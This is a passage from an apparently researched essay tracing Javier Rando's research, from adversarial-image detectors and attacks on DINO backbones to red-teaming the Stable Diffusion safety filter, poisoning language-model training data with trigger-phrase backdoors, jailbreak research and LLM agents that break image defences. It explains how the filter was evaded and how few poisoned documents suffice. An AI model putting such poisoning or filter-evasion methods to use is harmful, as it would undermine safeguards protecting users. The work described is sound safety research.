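At the main ICML conference that year, Florian Tramèr, later Rando's doctoral adviser, presented a way to judge such detection results without running an attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), he proved that anyone with a robust detector can turn it into a classifier that withstands changes half as large.

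Here a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the right class or rejects. Now suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2, which gives x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a class, give that class as the answer.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and answer with that picture's class.

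The search must succeed, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any other picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and at that distance the detector's class is always right, so the answer is correct. The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 is far too slow to produce a usable classifier in practice. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argued that data, more than computing power, seems to limit how robust classifiers can be. A detector is therefore suspect if its results imply a classifier far more robust than the best known one. He checked 14 published detectors, and the results of 12 implied such a classifier.

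His conversion adds up the possible errors:

robust error ≤ false-alarm rate + miss rate + ordinary classification error

The DINO detector's 99.5% accuracy on equal numbers of clean and altered pictures means that its false-alarm and missed-attack rates sum to 1%. The classifier's ordinary error is 2.7%. If the detector did as well against every attack within ε = 0.03, the two together would be robust on at least 96.3% of pictures. That would imply that a slow classifier exists with 96.3% accuracy at half that ε, 0.015, or about 4/255. The best classifier for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, reached 79% at 4/255. The comparison is rough because the pictures are different, but 96.3% from a backbone that never saw an attack in training would have been a breakthrough.

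Rando and his co-authors did not claim this, and their results rule it out. A PGD change of 0.001 is well within the limit of 0.03, and the same detector was 50.2% accurate on changes that small, which is no better than guessing. Those changes made the undefended classifier wrong on 10.8% of pictures, so for about one picture in ten, a permitted change fooled the classifier and got past the detector. Changes between 0.001 and 0.03 would probably do more damage, since an attacker could look for a size that is large enough to fool the classifier but too small to trigger the detector.

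Tramèr's theorem shows how much a high detection score would imply if the score held in the worst case. It doesn't prove that any particular detector fails, and it doesn't provide an attack. A detector can also pass his check and still be vulnerable, as with Roth and colleagues' detector, which was one of the two whose figures implied nothing extraordinary but had already been broken by adaptive attacks.

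### Later tests of DINO models

DINO's successor, DINOv2, is now a common backbone for tasks from classification to depth estimation, so more researchers have attacked it. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) trained a classification head on a frozen DINOv2 ViT-S. The classifier's accuracy was 96.3% on unaltered pictures, 95.8% after JPEG compression and 94.5% after blurring. A white-box attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

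They then attacked the backbone alone, without knowledge of the head or the task, by pushing the latent representation as far as possible from its original direction. When they targeted the patch tokens, accuracy fell to 0.1%. This attack is a problem for any defence that changes only the head, because the backbone is public and an attacker can prepare the images in advance. In a test with ten classes, retraining the whole backbone for the task raised accuracy on such images from 0.2% to 92.4%. An attacker who had the retrained weights could still attack them directly.

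Researchers have not yet settled whether DINO's training makes a model more or less robust than supervised training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven self-supervised methods with supervised training on ResNet-50 and found most of the seven more robust. DINO only tied with supervised training, as both models lost 55% of their accuracy when averaged over many attacks. Under FGSM, DINO kept 24.7% and the supervised model 38.8%, a gap in the same direction as in the 2022 paper.

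DINO did better on a vision transformer, where ViT-B lost 42%, but Çağatan and colleagues had no supervised transformer for comparison. Their averages also include attacks that apply one fixed change to every image. These attacks are much weaker than PGD, so the 42% loss does not contradict the collapse to zero.

*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports a more favourable result for attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, some of them built on DINOv2. Even white-box PGD succeeded against the DINOv2 detectors no more than 62% of the time, which the paper attributes to the stability of features learned without labels. The task has only two answers, real or fake, and a success rate of up to 62% is still a serious problem.

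*DINOv3* (2025) reports that the newest version of DINO gets the best results among the models compared on ImageNet-C, a set of pictures with noise, blur and similar damage. This is weak evidence of robustness to attacks, since *Beyond Classification* (2025) confirms that DINOv2 also copes well with ordinary distortions but collapses under plain PGD.

Researchers are still looking for defences that leave the backbone frozen. *Dithering Defense* (2026) proposes dithering each image, which reduces the number of colour levels, before passing it to a backbone such as DINOv2. In *Robustness Tokens* (2025), Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy added ten secret learned tokens to DINOv2's input. Without the tokens, PGD at 8/255 cut the ImageNet accuracy of four sizes of DINOv2 from 80.0–85.5% to at most 0.3%. With them, accuracy under attack was 31.9% for the smallest model and 63.1% for the largest.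 But Pulfer et al. crafted the attacks without the tokens, just as Rando and his co-authors had crafted theirs without the defence, so these figures hold only as long as the tokens stay secret.

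## From defending classifiers to testing language models (late 2022 to 2026)

Within three months of the ICML workshop, Rando turned from defending classifiers to attacking a safety system already in public use. Since then he has worked mostly on language models, studying how attackers can corrupt the models' training data and how researchers can tell whether a defence works.

Rando was interested in AI safety before either of the 2022 papers. His CV lists a $30,000 scholarship from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, for his master's degree in 2021, under a programme for people working to improve the long-term future. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him another $30,000 to join New York University (NYU) as a visiting researcher. According to an older version of his homepage, he began researching the truthfulness of language models with NYU's He He on 2 July 2022, the same month as the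 workshop.

The two papers may still have shaped how he pursued that interest, but Rando doesn't draw the connection himself. In his statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Javier Rando* page, he worries about controlling systems that may become more intelligent than people. He gives red-teaming language models, or deliberately attacking them to find their weaknesses, as an example of relevant research, but mentions neither paper. The evidence for an influence is therefore the similarity between his earlier and later work.

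### The Stable Diffusion safety filter

The first of these similarities appeared in October 2022, in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022). The paper, which Florian Tramèr co-authored, examined the filter that came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had released publicly that August. It won a best paper award at a NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety.

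The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and captions into vectors, so that a picture lands close to a caption that describes it. It blacks out a generated picture x if

cos(e(x), cₖ) > tₖ for any k from 1 to 17

Here e(x) is the picture's vector, cₖ is the vector of a sensitive concept and tₖ is that concept's threshold. The cosine is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions. Three more concepts, called "special care" concepts, all refer to children. If a picture is close to one of them, the thresholds for the other 17 concepts are lower.

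The code was public, but the developers had released the concepts only as vectors, without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the filter did nothing about violence or gore. Simply rewording a prompt could also get sexual images past the filter, in one case about half the time. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz instead.

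The filter resembles the detector in the DINO paper. Both apply a simple rule to a latent representation, and both miss what their designers didn't prepare for (violence for the filter, the Carlini-Wagner attack for the detector). This time, Rando was testing the filter as an attacker would.

The developers said they had hidden the words to spare users from explicit text. Rando and his co-authors accepted the reason but thought the secrecy did more harm than good, because someone building an app on Stable Diffusion couldn't tell that the app needed a separate filter for violence. They cited the long-standing computer security principle that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. They also argued that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably prevent misuse better than any filter on the output.

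### Poisoned training data

Rando started his doctorate at ETH Zurich in September 2023, with Tramèr and Mrinmaya Sachan as advisers. His main subject became data poisoning, in which an attacker alters a model's training data to change its behaviour.

An attacker can use any of three stages of a language model's training to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and often train it on human feedback. In the feedback stage, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly.

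Rando first studied human feedback, in a master's project that Tramèr supervised. He and Tramèr showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023, presented at the ICLR conference in 2024) that poisoned feedback can plant a phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

Such an attacker needs a way into the developer's own data. Pre-training is more exposed because anyone can publish text on the web (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). Rando worked on pre-training poisoning during an internship at Meta in the summer of 2024. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on poisoned text and then turned them into chatbots. When they poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, three of four attacks had a measurable effect on the finished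 chatbot. An attack that makes the model produce gibberish needed only 0.001%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers need about the same number of poisoned samples whatever the model's size, not a fixed percentage of its training data. Larger models are therefore not harder to poison, even though they train on more text. Rando designed and ran the main experiments, with advice from Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones at Anthropic.

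They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with random text. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They repeated every setting three times, for 72 models in all.

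They measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and a rise of more than 50 meant the output was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack didn't work reliably at any size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack had required a fixed 0.001% of the training text, an attacker would have needed about 1,500 documents for the largest model, or about 155,000 at 0.1%.

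Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

Anthropic, which worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, wrote that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The models in the pre-training experiments were never turned into chatbots, so it is unknown whether their backdoors would have survived that step. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The pattern also does not hold for every kind of poisoning. A commenter on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*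 noted that the attack described there depends on the poisoned fraction of the data.

Anthropic also argued that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the poison. With adversarial examples, the attacker has the advantage of moving second.

By the time of this study, Rando was working at both Anthropic and ETH. In April 2026, he described himself on his homepage as a safety researcher at Anthropic who was finishing his doctorate, and listed data poisoning first among his current interests.

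### Harder problems than small changes to pixels

In February 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues published *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They note that ten years of research had not made image classifiers robust to small changes to an image, although that problem is simple to state. They argue that the problems researchers now study in language models are worse in almost every respect.

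| | Small changes to images | Attacks on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | The classifier gives a wrong class | The model gives a "harmful" answer, a term with no formal definition |
| Attacker's limits | For example, 8/255 per pixel | Any input, and sometimes changes to the model itself |
| Search for attacks | Gradients lead to strong attacks automatically | Words are discrete, and people often find the best attacks |
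| Score for a defence | Accuracy on a test set | Often the verdict of another language model |
| Repeating a test | Anyone can rerun it on the same model | Companies may update the model without notice |

Researchers limit how much an attack can change an image's pixels so that the correct answer stays the same. If someone replaces a cat with a dog in a picture and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is right. Requests to a language model have no such natural limit, because instructions for building a bomb are harmful whatever the request looked like. Without an agreed limit, it is hard to compare one defence with another.

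Scoring is difficult because researchers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence could run the same judge internally and block everything it flags. That defence would get a perfect score, even if it let through every harmful answer the judge misses.

Rando and colleagues apply the argument to six areas, including jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse) and data poisoning. They warn that proper poisoning experiments require training models from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars for a leading model. The 250-document study, published eight months later, avoided part of this difficulty by using far smaller models and a backdoor whose effect could be measured with a single number. This fits the position paper's advice that researchers who want scientific understanding should choose narrow, well-defined problems.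 But the backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is much less dangerous than the behaviour people fear, so the study gave up some realism for precision.

The position paper answers four opposing views. The first is that the new problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security problems. Rando and his co-authors don't really dispute this, and they accept that showing a real system is vulnerable is valuable even when nobody can define "harm" exactly. But they argue that a field that can't solve carefully limited problems has little hope of solving unlimited ones.

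Rando and his co-authors argue that it is hard to define what a language model must never output, and to test that it never does, because the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms. They are responding to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, since a language model only has to avoid certain answers altogether, whereas a classifier has to label pictures of guacamole "guacamole" and never give cats that label.

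Some researchers hope to prevent such answers by finding directions in a model's internal representations that signal harmful behaviour. The position paper comes closest to Rando's 2022 work when it notes, citing Carlini and Wagner, that similar methods once detected adversarial images until newer attacks beat them. The same objection applies to Rando's own two detectors. However, he had continued to work on other kinds of detector, and at Meta he co-wrote a paper on Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens conversations about images.

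A third group trusts systems with many layers of protection, some of them secret. According to the position paper, these systems do protect users, but their secrecy keeps outsiders from testing them properly. Rando had earlier raised the same objection to the Stable Diffusion filter.

Rando and his co-authors partly accept the last view, that newer models are already harder to attack. They agree that average attacks fail more often, but they see little improvement against the strongest ones. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes their position difficult to refute, because nobody can show that the worst case has improved without a reliable way to find the strongest attack on a language model.

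### Pixels and words

In the two 2022 papers, PGD followed gradients to attack images, while TextFooler had to search for changes to text. This fits the claim that words are harder to optimise over than pixels. According to the position paper, the best automated attacks on language models were still close to random search in early 2025, and human experts did better.

Attackers can alter pixels again when a model accepts images as well as text. While at Meta, Rando co-wrote *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024), which studies images that jailbreak such models. People have also remained useful as attackers. OATML, a machine-learning group at Oxford, lists Rando as a co-author of a report on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models.

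Automated attacks on text have improved since the position paper. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented attack algorithms that significantly outperformed more than 30 earlier ones at jailbreaking models and planting hostile instructions in their input. *Claudini* compared these algorithms only with other algorithms, so it doesn't show whether automated attacks now beat the best human attackers.

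Rando has also used pixel optimisation for a purpose other than attack. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, wanted to know whether a model that handles both pictures and text represents the word "Jupiter" and a picture of Jupiter in similar ways. For a word w and a layer ℓ of the network, they searched for the image

I* = arg max over I of sim(rep_ℓ(I), rep_ℓ(w))

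where rep_ℓ is the representation at that layer and sim is the cosine similarity. The search starts from a plain grey picture and follows gradients, as an adversarial attack does.

Plain optimisation tends to find patterns that exploit one model's quirks. Such patterns are useful to an attacker, but Wybitul and colleagues needed to avoid them, so they built each image from coarse and fine layers and shifted it at random during the search. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the search, what the finished image depicted. If a second model recognises the picture, the first model's representation of the word probably contained real visual information.

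With a hint about the category, GPT-5 could recognise images made from the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, for about half of the animals and 70% of the seasons. Without the hint, it could reliably recognise only animals. Rando had measured how far attacks transfer between models in 2022 to judge a threat, whereas this work used transfer as evidence that an image meant something.

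### The case against more jailbreak papers

Rando criticised research on both attacks and defences. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, he compared jailbreak research, in which paper after paper reported a slightly higher success rate, to the contest over ImageNet accuracy.

Rando asks researchers to decide before they start whether they expect to find a new vulnerability or just a stronger attack on a known one. He thinks stronger attacks on known vulnerabilities are of little academic interest, and notes that people still test models with GCG, an early automated attack, rather than its slightly better successors. In his view, a paper belongs at a main conference if it breaks a defence that is supposed to be robust or examines a new kind of system, such as AI agents. He does not think another fictional scenario for a role-playing attack qualifies, or a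 small variation that gets past the latest patch.

Rando added three objections that colleagues had raised:

- Researchers are poor judges of their own impact, so reviewers should share the responsibility. He agreed, but thought that such a post could still prompt reflection, and recommended discussing a project with outsiders early on.
- Incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but wanted them to choose problems where their work would make more difference.
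- Systems are becoming more robust in practice. He accepted this too, but put most of the gain down to closed systems with many components, all of which someone had still managed to break.

His answer to the first objection is the least convincing, because a researcher who overrates a project will probably also overrate the novelty of the vulnerability it exploits.

According to the post, people who build defences should also follow the lessons of research on adversarial images. The two papers from 2022 do not meet that standard because both left adaptive attacks to future work.

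### Language models against the old defences

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, which is one reason so many defences are not properly tested. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work. Their benchmark gives a model the code of a published defence against adversarial images and 1,000 images to alter within a fixed limit, usually 8/255. The attack succeeds if it reduces the defended classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

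To assemble the defences, they searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. They narrowed these down to 211 varied defences with public code, but most of the code no longer ran, leaving 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences that Google researchers had rewritten as clean, simple exercises for a course.

The table gives the share of defences that each attacker broke. The first two rows are from the March 2025 version, and the last two are from the version Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at ICML that July.

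| Attacker | Course exercises (%) | Research code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

Success on the exercises was a poor predictor of success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences.

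Much of the difficulty came before the attack itself. The agent worked in four steps: run the defended classifier, make it possible to compute gradients through it, try a single FGSM step, and extend that to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 research defences, 20 of them at the first step and nine at the second. No model in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the release didn't contain.

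Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models could have seen in training. But when Carlini and colleagues gave a model the relevant attack paper, it did not do significantly better.

The best score on research code rose from 21% to 37% between March and July 2025. Language models have improved a great deal since then, particularly at programming, so current ones would probably score higher. A defence that relies on attackers lacking the time or skill to adapt to it is therefore less reliable than it was in 2022.
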